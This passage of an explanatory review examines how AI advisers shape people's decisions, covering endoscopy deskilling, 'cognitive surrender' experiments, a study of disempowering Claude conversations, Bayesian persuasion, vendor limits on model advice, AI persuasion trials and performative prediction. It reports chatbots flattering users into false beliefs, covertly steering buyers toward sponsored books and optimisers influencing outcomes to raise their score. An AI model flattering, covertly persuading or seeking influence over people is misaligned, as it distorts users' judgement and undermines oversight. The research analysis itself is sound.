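The doctors may also have been more rushed, with nearly twice as many procedures to do. The usual check is how long they spent looking as they withdrew the camera, but the records did not include this. Some of the fall could also be regression to the mean, where more ordinary figures tend to follow unusually high ones. The centre with the highest starting rate, 39.7%, had the largest drop, about 12 percentage points.

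Lost skill alone does not easily explain another result. In the later period, doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it a few months earlier. The difference was not statistically significant, but randomised trials had led people to expect an increase of about eight percentage points. The doctors may have become less attentive even with the AI on, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues favour an explanation like the first. They suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI by comparing doctors using it with unaided doctors whose performance it had already worsened.

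Even if AI caused the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. Three months is probably too short for doctors with decades of practice to lose the ability to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they worked without assistance. That sounds more like a habit of waiting for the AI to flag something, which persists when it is off. A habit might be easier to reverse than a lost skill, although either would leave patients with more missed adenomas.

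Sánchez found no other study that directly examined how clinicians perform without AI after they have used it, and he treats this one as an early signal. Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote the study, told Scientific American that more studies are needed to confirm the effect and that there is no established remedy.

### Cognitive surrender in three experiments

The hospital studies involve experts, while Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested general reasoning in a broader group of people. They call adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". They contrast it with offloading, in which a person delegates part of a task but keeps reasoning about it, as one might with a calculator. They ran three preregistered experiments (with hypotheses recorded in advance), with 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials in total.

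Participants answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which consists of puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants could consult a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-4o next to each question. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some questions and the tempting wrong one to others, at random, with a short explanation each time.

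The table gives the percentage of questions that participants answered correctly and, for those who consulted the chatbot, the percentage of cases in which they followed its advice.

| Experiment and condition | Correct without AI | Correct with accurate AI | Correct with faulty AI | Followed accurate AI | Followed faulty AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.8 | 71.0 | 31.5 | 92.7 | 79.8 |
| 2, no time limit | 46.9 | 80.0* | 20.4* | 80.3 | 74.6 |
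| 2, 30 seconds per question | 32.6 | 71.3* | 12.1* | 67.4 | 72.3 |
| 3, no incentives | 42.4 | 68.5 | 30.7 | 87.6 | 80.0 |
| 3, incentives and feedback | 64.2 | 81.0 | 45.5 | 92.2 | 57.7 |

*Only participants who used the chatbot at least twice.

The first experiment tested 359 people in a laboratory, 121 of them without a chatbot. Accurate AI raised the share of correct answers by 25 percentage points, and faulty AI lowered it by about 14 (15 in the paper's abstract). These averages include the questions on which people never opened the chatbot, almost half of the total.

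Participants who consulted a faulty chatbot followed it about 80% of the time, but this figure overstates how often it misled them. The chatbot's wrong answer was the one that people tend to give anyway, and more than half of the answers without AI were wrong. Participants opened the chatbot on 53% of questions, and overall accuracy fell by 14 points. If they answered the other questions as they would have without the chatbot, the whole fall came from the questions on which they opened it. Faulty advice then turned a correct answer into a wrong one in roughly 27 of every 100 consultations. In most of the other cases where people followed the advice, they would probably have been wrong without it.

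People with access to the chatbot were also more confident, averaging 77% compared with 65% for those without it, although the chatbot was wrong about half the time. Confidence did not fall significantly among those who happened to receive more wrong answers. In the third experiment, participants rated their confidence in each answer separately and were about equally confident whether the AI had been right or wrong. Surrender would therefore be hard to detect by asking people how sure they are.

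The second experiment, with 485 people, gave some of them only 30 seconds per question. Time pressure did not make them consult the chatbot more often, but it reduced accuracy by a similar amount whether the AI was right or wrong. Regular users under time pressure got 71.3% of questions right with accurate advice, far more than people working unaided with no time limit, but only 12.1% with faulty advice. Pooling the experiments, Shaw and Nave found that when people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, those under time pressure overrode it and answered correctly 6.2% of the time, about 12 points less than those without time pressure.

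In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and an entry into a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They overrode faulty advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the other participants, and also followed accurate advice slightly more often. So they were better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious.

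But faulty advice still made people much less accurate. With incentives and feedback, people using a faulty AI got 45.5% right, nearly 19 points below what equally motivated people achieved without AI. Without incentives, the gap was about 12 points. The comparison is imprecise because each person answered only one question without AI, but it provides no evidence that incentives and feedback reduced the harm from faulty advice relative to unaided work. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, which matters because a hospital could reward its managers for good decisions but would struggle to tell them within seconds whether a bed plan was right.

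People who trusted AI more followed its faulty advice more often, while those who scored higher on a test of reasoning ability, or who enjoyed thinking hard, were better at resisting it.

### When surrender makes sense

Shaw and Nave caution that cognitive surrender is not inherently irrational, since deferring to a statistically better system may be the best policy. Their data support this. The chatbot in the first experiment was wrong about half the time, but people with access to it answered about 51% of questions correctly overall, compared with 46% for those without it, because its good advice prevented more mistakes than its bad advice caused. They also had some reason to trust it, since they did not know that anyone had tampered with it.

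A person can therefore benefit from surrender and still fail to notice bad advice. Whether that matters depends on how much harm the bad advice does and whether anyone else will catch it. High stakes make a missed error worse, but they also make it more harmful to ignore a system that is usually better, as in the mammography trial. So it seems too simple to say, as Shaw did in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, that turning off thought can be good in many instances but that "we don't want that to be happening" in high-stakes settings such as health care.

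Logic puzzles are also limited evidence about managers. Shaw and Nave acknowledge that their test captures one form of reasoning and that they observed people in a single controlled session. A participant in a puzzle experiment has no professional reputation to protect and no colleagues to ask. Participants also lack the local knowledge that may give a bed manager reason to doubt a plan, such as knowing that a ward has a broken lift.

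On the other hand, unlike a puzzle, a winter staffing plan has no single correct answer that anyone can check with a little arithmetic. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to verify. It also describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that found a similar pattern to Shaw and Nave's. Correct advice made accurate decisions much more likely, and incorrect advice made the professionals less accurate than they were without help. The effect therefore extends beyond puzzles, though its size in a real hospital is unknown.

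In most such experiments people have to give an answer, but a manager can also say that she does not know and ask for more information. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that AI advice makes people less willing to admit they don't know, even when the advice is wrong and they are paid for accuracy. This could matter a lot in an organisation, where investigations often start because someone admits ignorance. However, the AI in that experiment was almost always wrong, and nobody has tested whether the effect is as large when advice is usually correct. Hospitals would mostly be using systems that are usually correct, since they would probably not keep one that was usually wrong.

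### Good advice that people reject

People also ignore machines that are right. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, 170 of the 485 participants consulted the chatbot once or never, and they did about as well as people without access to it. In the first experiment, participants who consulted the chatbot rejected its answer in 7.3% of the cases where it was correct. Shaw and Nave cite earlier research by Dietvorst and colleagues (2015), which found that people often avoid an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, and by Logg and colleagues (2019), which found that people often prefer an algorithm's judgement to a human's.

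In the trial reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), physicians may have lost more by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice. Fifty physicians worked through difficult written cases. Half had access to OpenAI's GPT-4, and the other half had only conventional resources. Blinded experts scored their reasoning. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92% on the same cases.

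The physicians with GPT-4 therefore had a system that could outperform them, but gained little or nothing from it. Goh and colleagues suggest that they may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, or failed to ask the right questions. The trial tested neither explanation. If poor questions were the cause, the physicians cannot have rejected the good advice, because they never received it.

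A trial in real specialist care also found no sign that doctors had stopped judging the advice they received. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compares the clinical notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help with those of doctors who did not. A classifier could not reliably tell the two sets of notes apart, and the researchers found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. They concluded that the doctors had not simply adopted the chatbot's content. However, the notes would also look alike if the chatbot had mostly suggested what the doctors would have written anyway, so the comparison does not show what they would have done with bad advice.

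People who cannot tell good advice from bad will reject some of the good and accept some of the bad. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people followed accurate advice only 13 percentage points more often than faulty advice. In the second, those under time pressure followed faulty advice slightly more often than accurate advice, perhaps because the faulty answer was also the one that had come to mind first. With incentives and feedback, the difference rose to almost 35 points in favour of accurate advice. If an organisation only encouraged its managers to override advice more often, this difference would not necessarily increase, because they might reject more good advice along with the bad.

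### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

All these studies measure judgement against a correct answer. But many decisions also depend on what a person cares about, and advice on these can go wrong without any factual mistake. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by defining a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not true to their own values, or their actions do not fit those values.

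They give the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might convince her that the forest is degraded scrubland. It might leave her facts intact but pressure her into ranking economic needs above the environment, which she would not have done herself. Or she might keep both her facts and her values but, because she is busy, ask the AI to write her public comment and submit a text that does not express her position.

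By this definition, neither deference nor loss of skill is disempowering in itself. Sharma and colleagues point out that a person who can no longer navigate by the stars has lost nothing important if she has satellite navigation. Losing a skill matters if a person needs it to see her situation accurately or act on her values. An endoscopist arguably needs to be able to find adenomas herself, because the software sometimes misses them.

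Sharma and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest. The second model's ratings were within one severity level of a human's more than 95% of the time. Since the researchers could rarely tell a user's real values from a transcript, they mainly measured the potential for disempowerment rather than disempowerment itself.

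The AI might have severely distorted a user's view of reality in only 0.076% of conversations. It usually did this by flattering or agreeing with the user, for example by confirming their belief that relatives and government agencies were conspiring against them. Conversations in which it might have severely distorted a user's value judgements or actions were even less common. But Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 that might severely distort a user's view of reality.

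Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health care and wellness, but in fewer than 1% of those about software development. People asked the AI whether a partner was abusive, or had it write their messages word for word. Some later told the AI that they regretted sending those messages. The researchers found such signs of actual disempowerment affecting beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and affecting actions in 0.018%. These figures are probably underestimates, because a user who regrets following advice may never return to say so.

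In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, even where users had apparently adopted false beliefs. Approval was below average only where users showed signs, often including regret, of having acted or judged against their own values. People seem to object once they notice the problem, but they may not notice that a belief is false. If so, their approval is a poor measure of whether advice is good, and a developer who trains a model on it may reward the wrong behaviour. However, the ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated better answers.

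In a sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025, Sharma and colleagues found that potential disempowerment became more common, especially from about June 2025. They do not attribute the rise to any single cause. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 shortly before, but the increase was gradual, which suggests that the new models were not the only cause. A shift towards personal subjects does not fully explain the rise either, because the rate also rose within those subjects. Users may have become more willing to reveal that they were vulnerable, or different people may have started leaving ratings. For example, if better models made fewer simple errors, fewer people would rate a conversation to complain about one, and personal conversations would make up more of the sample.

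These data have some relevance to organisations because they show that people sometimes hand over judgements about what is right without any employer telling them to, and that users can be pleased with advice that distorts their view of a situation. A hospital group that asked its managers whether they were satisfied with an advisory system might therefore learn little about whether they still judged its advice.

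But the rates do not carry over to organisations. The sample comes from one company's consumer product, and each conversation was studied separately, so the researchers could not follow what a user did next or how reliance grew over months. The definition of disempowerment also concerns a person's own values, whereas a manager acts on behalf of a principal. She may carry out a policy she personally dislikes without being disempowered.

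The low rate in technical subjects isn't very reassuring either. The hospital group's scoring formula, described earlier, includes a weight that sets how much waiting time is worth a pound. A conversation about that formula would look technical, and the filter might have removed it. Yet a manager who accepted the weight without thinking about it would have handed over a value judgement that affects every patient. To find out how often this happens, researchers would need to know what managers would have decided without the advice, and chat transcripts rarely contain that.

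## Control through options, summaries and persuasion

A manager who reads every recommendation and rejects the bad ones may still not control what she decides, because she can only judge what reaches her. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Taejin Park of the Bank for International Settlements lists sorting incoming cases, proposing options and condensing long documents among the tasks that make AI attractive to organisations. When AI does this work, it saves a manager's attention but also determines what she gets to consider.

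If staff across the hospital group file 200 incident reports a week, the AI system might pass on the ten it scores as most urgent. The manager may handle those ten perfectly, but if the scoring leaves out complaints about moving patients at night, she will never consider them. Park cites Ocasio (1997) for the view that organisations often fail because they do not notice or escalate a problem, rather than because they analyse it badly.

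An adviser can also steer a decision-maker by choosing which options to show her. If she prefers plan A to B and B to C, she will pick A when the system shows her all three but B when it leaves out A, and in both cases she follows her own values and makes no mistake. A missing option doesn't prove bad intent, because a bed-planning system could generate thousands of plans, more than anyone could read. It matters more whether she can find out that A exists, for instance by asking for the best plan that keeps elderly patients near their families.

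A summary can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. A half-page summary of a 60-page review might report that the winter ward cut waiting times but omit that staff sickness there doubled. Defaults can also determine the outcome. If a rota takes effect automatically while a manager is still undecided, the manager has in practice accepted it.

Putting an option first may have little effect. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) report experiments in which 2,012 frequent e-book readers each chose a book from a real catalogue. The researchers had secretly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, so about 20% of participants would have chosen a sponsored book at random. When a search engine ranked the sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one. When a chatbot placed them first but described them neutrally, 26.8% did. However,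 participants could still look at the other books, so the experiments do not show what happens when an adviser leaves an option out.

Wording can change a decision even if the facts stay the same. People tend to choose a safe option more often when its description mentions lives saved than when it mentions lives lost. Psychologists call this a framing effect. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), the two wordings produced a 19-point difference among students who had opened at most one card of further information. There was no clear difference in decisions made after opening more cards. Reading more may protect people from framing, but the students chose how many cards to open, so those who read more may have been harder to sway anyway.

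The wording of a question also affects a system's advice. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) compares language models' answers to high-stakes questions that described the same probabilities as gains or as losses. The recommendation changed between "yes", "uncertain" and "no" in 32.4% of 6,644 cases. Most of these changes were one step towards caution under the loss wording: 1,301 from "uncertain" to "no" and 681 from "yes" to "uncertain". An employee who wants a particular answer could therefore word the question to influence the advice a manager receives.

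### Steering a careful manager with accurate tests

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) proved in *Bayesian Persuasion* that an adviser can steer even a perfectly rational person who receives only accurate information and knows the adviser's goal. Their example is a prosecutor who wants convictions and chooses how to investigate. The same calculation applies when an adviser wants a hospital manager to approve equipment purchases.

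Of every 100 proposed purchases, 30 are worthwhile. The manager does not know which, and approves a purchase if it is at least 50% likely to be worthwhile. The adviser's objective is the number of approvals. If the adviser provides no information, she rejects everything, because each purchase has only a 30% chance of being worthwhile. If the adviser reveals everything, she approves the 30 good ones. The adviser gets the most approvals by designing a test that every worthwhile purchase passes, along with three in seven of the others:

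| | Worthwhile | Not worthwhile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the test | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Fails the test | 0 | 40 | 40 |

The manager works out that 30 of the 60 purchases that pass are worthwhile. A purchase that passes therefore has exactly a 50% chance of being worthwhile, so she approves it. She rejects any purchase that fails because she knows it is not worthwhile. She approves 60 purchases in 100, knowing that only 30 are worthwhile.

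The adviser has not made her too optimistic on average. A rational person's beliefs after a test must average out to her belief before it, and here they do: 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%. Lowering her belief from 30% to zero does not change her decision, because she would have rejected those purchases anyway, but raising it from 30% to 50% wins her approval.

The manager gains nothing from this. She decides 70 of the 100 purchases correctly, approving the 30 good ones and rejecting 40 of the 70 bad ones, but she would also have been right 70 times if she had rejected everything. A test that revealed which purchases were good would have let her get all 100 right.

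If a share p of purchases is worthwhile and she approves only those with at least a probability t of being worthwhile, with t above p, then at most p/t of all purchases can win approval. This is because worthwhile purchases must make up at least a share t of those she approves. Here the limit is 0.3/0.5, or 60%. If she could commit herself to approving only at 75%, the limit would fall to 40%. An adviser who redesigned the test to meet this standard would let through ten bad purchases in every 100 considered, instead of 30. If the adviser kept the old test, she would reject everything.

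Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that whatever an adviser can achieve with a complicated report, it can achieve with a signal that only recommends an action and that the other person always follows. So a manager may accept every recommendation without being lazy or subject to automation bias, because she may have thought about each one and correctly concluded that accepting it was no worse than refusing.

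The result depends on some strong assumptions. The adviser must commit to the test in advance and cannot change or hide a result once it is known. The manager must know how the test works. Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that this is realistic in some settings, such as registered clinical trials or an agency that rates hospitals by a fixed procedure. Software with a fixed scoring rule also applies the same rule to every case, but a vendor can update the software, and managers may not know what the rule is. Without commitment, the adviser could achieve at most 60% with a rational manager. A manager who overestimated the test's accuracy might approve more.

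The adviser also has to know how many purchases are worthwhile. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) drops this assumption and considers a prosecutor who knows only that a court convicts 40% of defendants. If earlier prosecutors all used the best possible strategy, only half of those convicted, or 20% of all defendants, were guilty. If they did not, the guilty share could be much higher. For the same reason, a system trained on past approvals could not tell from them how many purchases had been worthwhile.

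### Rival advisers

The manager in the example has only one adviser. The hospital group could add a second whose objective is to keep purchases down. This adviser could run a further test on the 60 purchases that passed, separating the 30 good ones from the 30 bad, and approvals would fall to 30. Whenever the manager is uncertain, giving her more information serves the objective of one of the two advisers.

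Gentzkow and Kamenica show that adding advisers, or making their interests less alike, cannot reduce how much information they reveal. Ravindran and Cui (2020), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, reach a stronger conclusion about advisers with directly opposed interests. If there are only two possibilities, such as a purchase being worthwhile or not, the manager learns the truth in every equilibrium as long as at least one adviser has a real stake in what the manager believes.

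*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) gives another reason for using rival advisers, which is that a single adviser is discouraged from looking for arguments on both sides. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) explains that the adviser's reward has to depend on the decision, because it is easier to verify which decision someone made than what information the adviser supplied. If he finds two opposing arguments, they cancel out, and his reward is the same as if he had found nothing.

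For example, a board might expand a ward, shrink it or leave it alone. Suppose that investigating either change has a 40% chance of producing a good argument for it. If the board pays one adviser whenever it changes the ward, he earns his fee 40% of the time by investigating one side. If he investigates both, he earns it when exactly one side yields an argument, which happens 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 48% of the time. The second investigation takes as much work as the first but adds only eight percentage points, so he may not bother. Paying him when the ward stays the same would not help, because he could earn that fee by doing nothing.

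Now the board hires two advocates and pays each only if it decides in her favour. If both investigate, each has a 24% chance of being paid. An advocate who does not investigate has no chance, so both have a reason to investigate and the board hears the arguments on both sides.

Rivalry between advocates can break down if one side succeeds early. Beniers and colleagues show that once one advocate has found her argument, the other can at best bring the decision back to the status quo, and will stop looking unless the board pays for that outcome too. They suggest that advocates search in turn, as when spending ministries make their case before the finance ministry looks for cuts. This takes longer, or leaves less time for each search.

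Software does not need a fee to look for arguments on both sides, so the argument about effort applies to AI only if training or commercial interests reward a system for changing decisions. The argument about opposed interests applies more easily. But two AI advisers with opposite instructions may miss the same arguments, particularly if they come from the same vendor, and competition between them will not bring those arguments to the manager's attention.

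Consulting several AI advisers may help a user even if they aren't opponents. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) considers a user who consults several AI models, each with somewhat different goals from hers. Under a condition called approximate market alignment, she can do as well as she would with one model that fully shared her goals. The condition could hold if every developer tried to match the user's goals but erred in a different direction. If they all erred in the same direction, consulting more models would presumably not help.

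### How far an organisation can move its adviser

The hospital group might also try to correct its adviser by giving it different instructions. Park argues that an organisation and its users can shift a commercial language model's recommendations only within the range that the vendor's training leaves open, which Park calls the behavioural feasible set. Park describes three levels of control. The vendor trains the model and sets its values, the organisation writes the prompts and designs the workflow, and individual users phrase the questions and judge the answers.

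To define this range, Park starts from the model's answers to a neutral question. If the model recommends option B in 90% of repeated trials, its baseline p₀ is 0.9. After the organisation adds some context, such as a financial crisis, the model recommends B with a new probability p. The feasible set contains every p for which

p ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀)) ≤ κ

The left side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. The right side, κ, is the largest departure the vendor's training allows, and it may differ between subjects.

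The divergence is measured in nats, which are like bits but use natural logarithms, so one bit is about 0.69 nats. Somebody who watches the recommendations gradually gains evidence that the model has left its baseline. If the divergence is D nats, each recommendation typically multiplies the odds that the model has left its baseline by e to the power of D.

To reverse its advice, the model has to recommend B less than half the time. So κ must be at least as large as the divergence at p = ½:

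| Baseline preference for B | Nats needed for a reversal | Typical change in the odds per recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.51 | 1.7 times |
| 0.99 | 1.61 | 5 times |
| 0.999 | 2.76 | 16 times |

A change from 90% to 99.9% makes the required departure more than five times as large, even though the model recommends B nearly every time in both cases. These thresholds depend only on the baseline, so κ cannot be inferred from them. Because nobody outside the vendor can observe κ, Park tested whether models changed their recommendations under pressure.

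The first experiment used 20 business dilemmas about physical safety, honesty, privacy, fairness, autonomy and the welfare of third parties. In one, tests at a food company show contamination that is below the legal limit but rising. The company can continue production and monitor the levels (option A) or halt production until it finds the source (option B). In every dilemma, option B was the choice that fitted the values vendors say they train for. Each model answered every dilemma 50 times in neutral wording and another 50 times under each of three pressures towards A: shareholders demanding profit, a threat of bankruptcy, and competitors who had already chosen A.

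Park tested small commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, one before alignment training and one after. A reversal means that a model favoured B when the wording was neutral but chose it less than half the time under a given pressure.

| Model | Dilemmas where it favoured B at first | Reversals under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before alignment training | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 (67%) |
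| Llama 3.1 8B, after alignment training | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 (9%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 (2%) |

Neither commercial model reversed its advice on physical safety or honesty. They differed most on the welfare of third parties, such as a supplier's workers, where GPT reversed its advice in seven of nine cases and Claude in one. A company's choice of vendor could therefore affect which recommendations its AI adviser reverses.

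In the second experiment, the two versions of Llama ranked the interests of shareholders, employees, customers, communities and sustainability in eight decisions, such as how a firm should cut costs. The earlier version put shareholders first in 69% of its 400 rankings and customers first in 8%. The later version put shareholders first in 28% and customers first in 42%. Training had changed whom the model favoured, but the average weights were almost as unequal as before, with their distance from equal weighting falling from 0.316 to 0.300.

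### From rigid answers to vendor control

Park concludes that vendors set limits that better prompting cannot change. The best evidence is the comparison between the Llama versions, which held the model's design and the prompts constant, so training must have caused the difference. However, that training also taught the model to follow instructions, and the earlier version is a poor example of a flexible adviser. It chose B 49% of the time when the wording was neutral, about the rate expected by chance, and one of its 20 reversals was a fall from 26 to 24 answers out of 50.

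Outsiders cannot compare the commercial models with their untrained versions. The models may keep recommending B because training leaves them no alternative, or because B is the better answer. Halting a food line when contamination is rising is sensible even if shareholders are impatient, and a good human consultant might recommend it 50 times out of 50. Park did not test people on the dilemmas, so the experiment cannot show that the models were less flexible than human advisers.

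The format may also have made the answers look more rigid. Models had to reply with a single letter, so they could not suggest a compromise such as a short halt. The cautious option was always labelled B and came last, so a preference for that letter or position would have looked like caution. Park deliberately kept the pressures short. A real company could give the model a detailed policy and the reasons for it, which might change its advice more.

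GPT's results also cast doubt on using the thresholds to predict reversals. GPT chose B in every neutral answer to all 20 dilemmas, so its measured baseline was the same for each. But all three pressures moved it almost completely to A on whether subscriptions should renew automatically, and none did so on any safety dilemma. Fifty identical answers cannot reliably distinguish a baseline of 93% from one of 99.9%, although reversing the first takes about 0.66 nats and reversing the second takes about 2.76.

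Training can clearly change a system's advice without giving the vendor control over it, if control means setting a goal and reliably achieving it. A vendor can influence thousands of decisions without having chosen which way to influence them. The ranking experiment, for example, does not show that Meta intended to put customers ahead of shareholders.

Some rigidity is also a deliberate safety measure. A model that stopped warning about contaminated food as soon as someone mentioned bankruptcy would be a dangerous adviser. Park accepts this and describes vendors' limits as a response to liability, regulation and the risk to their reputation. But a limit strict enough to prevent harmful advice may also prevent legitimate advice. For instance, an organisation might have a legal duty to allocate scarce medical resources by clinical criteria, but its AI system might not endorse this because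 the vendor trained it to avoid discrimination.

Park adds that organisations may be especially willing to hand over decisions that their staff disagree about. A system that rules out some options can end an argument between a finance director and a nursing director, for example. But if the directors never have to settle such arguments themselves, they may become worse at it and depend more on the vendor's priorities. The experiments did not test this, but if Park is right, managers would have a reason to welcome limits on their own choices.

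### How persuasive language models are

An AI adviser can also argue for an option. The largest experiments on this concern political opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the average effect was 9.4 points. GPT-4o shifted opinions 41% more in conversation than with a 200-word written message.

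Personal information about the participant added only 0.43 points to the models' persuasive effect. Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. But two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness. A small open model became about as persuasive as the weaker of those versions when the researchers added a second model that picked the most promising of at least 12 possible replies. An organisation could therefore build a persuasive adviser without using the largest model.

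The most effective of the eight strategies that the researchers gave the models was to supply plenty of facts and evidence. Its average effect was 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Appeals to the participant's moral values did worse than the plain instruction. Hackenburg and colleagues found that models were generally more persuasive when they made a larger number of checkable claims.

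But those claims were often less accurate. When the newer version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% when it was told to use other strategies. The falsehoods do not seem to have made it more persuasive, because a model told to invent facts was no more persuasive than one told to use real ones. A model that produces many claims quickly probably also gets more of them wrong.

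In later experiments, AI was more persuasive than skilled humans. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. These debaters helped to choose the issues, were paid to prepare, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group shifted opinions on British policy issues, compared with a chat on an unrelated topic.

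| Persuader | Shift in agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The advantage seems to come from the amount of information AI can deliver. Debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers made AI write at human length and speed, the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The restriction changed both length and speed, so it does not show which mattered more. But the number of claims also predicted how persuasive the different groups of humans were.

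Participants were poor at noticing when these claims were false. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether they thought their partner had made things up. This is a problem for a manager who relies on her scepticism, especially if the system gives her 40 reasons for a plan and she has time to check three.

In another experiment, AI persuaded people to give more to charity. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to a professional canvasser raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and talking to AI raised it by about 21 pence.

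These effects fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the effect of AI on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. This matters a great deal for political campaigns but less in an organisation, because a manager who signs a contract on the afternoon she is persuaded is still bound by it after the argument has stopped convincing her.

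However, a hospital manager could be harder to persuade than these participants. They were paid volunteers talking about public policy with a stranger, while she knows her wards and has colleagues to consult. AI's lead over humans was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points). The researchers also instructed the models to persuade, whereas a hospital would normally ask for the best plan.

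The book experiment by Salvi and colleagues is closer to ordinary advice, because participants had asked for recommendations. When the researchers told the chatbot to steer them towards sponsored books, 61.2% chose one, compared with 26.8% when it only placed those books first. Fewer than a quarter of them reported noticing any bias. Adding a warning and a "Sponsored" label reduced the share to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its aim, the share fell to 40.7%, but even fewer people noticed any bias.

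Participants were also reluctant to change their minds afterwards. They could exchange their book for a dollar, and learning which books were sponsored reduced the share who kept theirs by only about five percentage points. But most had preferred the dollar from the start, so the choice of book cannot have mattered much to them. A manager accountable for an overcrowded ward has more reason to question her adviser's recommendations.

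## Whether an optimiser has reason to influence or control people

An advisory system might come to influence managers even if nobody instructs it to, as researchers instructed the chatbots in the persuasion experiments.

Discussions of this danger often treat three claims as one. The first, that advice changes people's behaviour as a side effect, is beyond doubt. The second is that changing people's behaviour can raise a system's score. Experiments show that it can, and that training then produces more of this influence. The third is that control over people helps with almost any goal, so a capable optimiser would seek it whatever its objective. This claim rests mainly on theory, and philosophers dispute how much the theory implies about real systems.

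Here, an optimiser has reason to influence people if influencing them would raise its score, whether or not it has wishes.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A hospital forecasts surges in patients so that it can open an extra ward and keep waits shorter than they would otherwise be. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) distinguishes the need for accuracy from the wish to move events towards a particular outcome, and gives the example of a medical prediction that helps doctors prevent the condition it predicts.

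Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, called predictions performative when they influence the outcome they aim to predict. Economists and policy-makers had long known about such effects, but machine learning had mostly treated the world as a fixed source of data. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the process as a cycle in which developers optimise a model and its deployment then shifts the data. If θ stands for a model's settings and D(θ) for the data that arise once people use the model, then

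performative risk of θ = average error of θ on data from D(θ)

The model appears twice, because it makes the predictions and also helps to determine what happens.

Suppose the hospital group's system forecasts whether patients of a certain kind will stay longer than a week. Staff put off arranging care at home if it forecasts a long stay, and start at once if it forecasts a short one.

| Forecast | Patients who stay longer than a week | Forecasts that prove right |
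|---|---|---|
| Long stay | 90% | 90% |
| Short stay | 20% | 80% |

Both forecasts are performatively stable, meaning that each is the best prediction for the data it brings about. If developers retrain the model on records from wards that received one of these forecasts, it will keep making that forecast. But only "long" is performatively optimal, meaning that it has the lowest error once its own effect on the outcome is counted. An optimiser that could compare the two would choose "long" and keep most of these patients in hospital to gain ten percentage points of accuracy.

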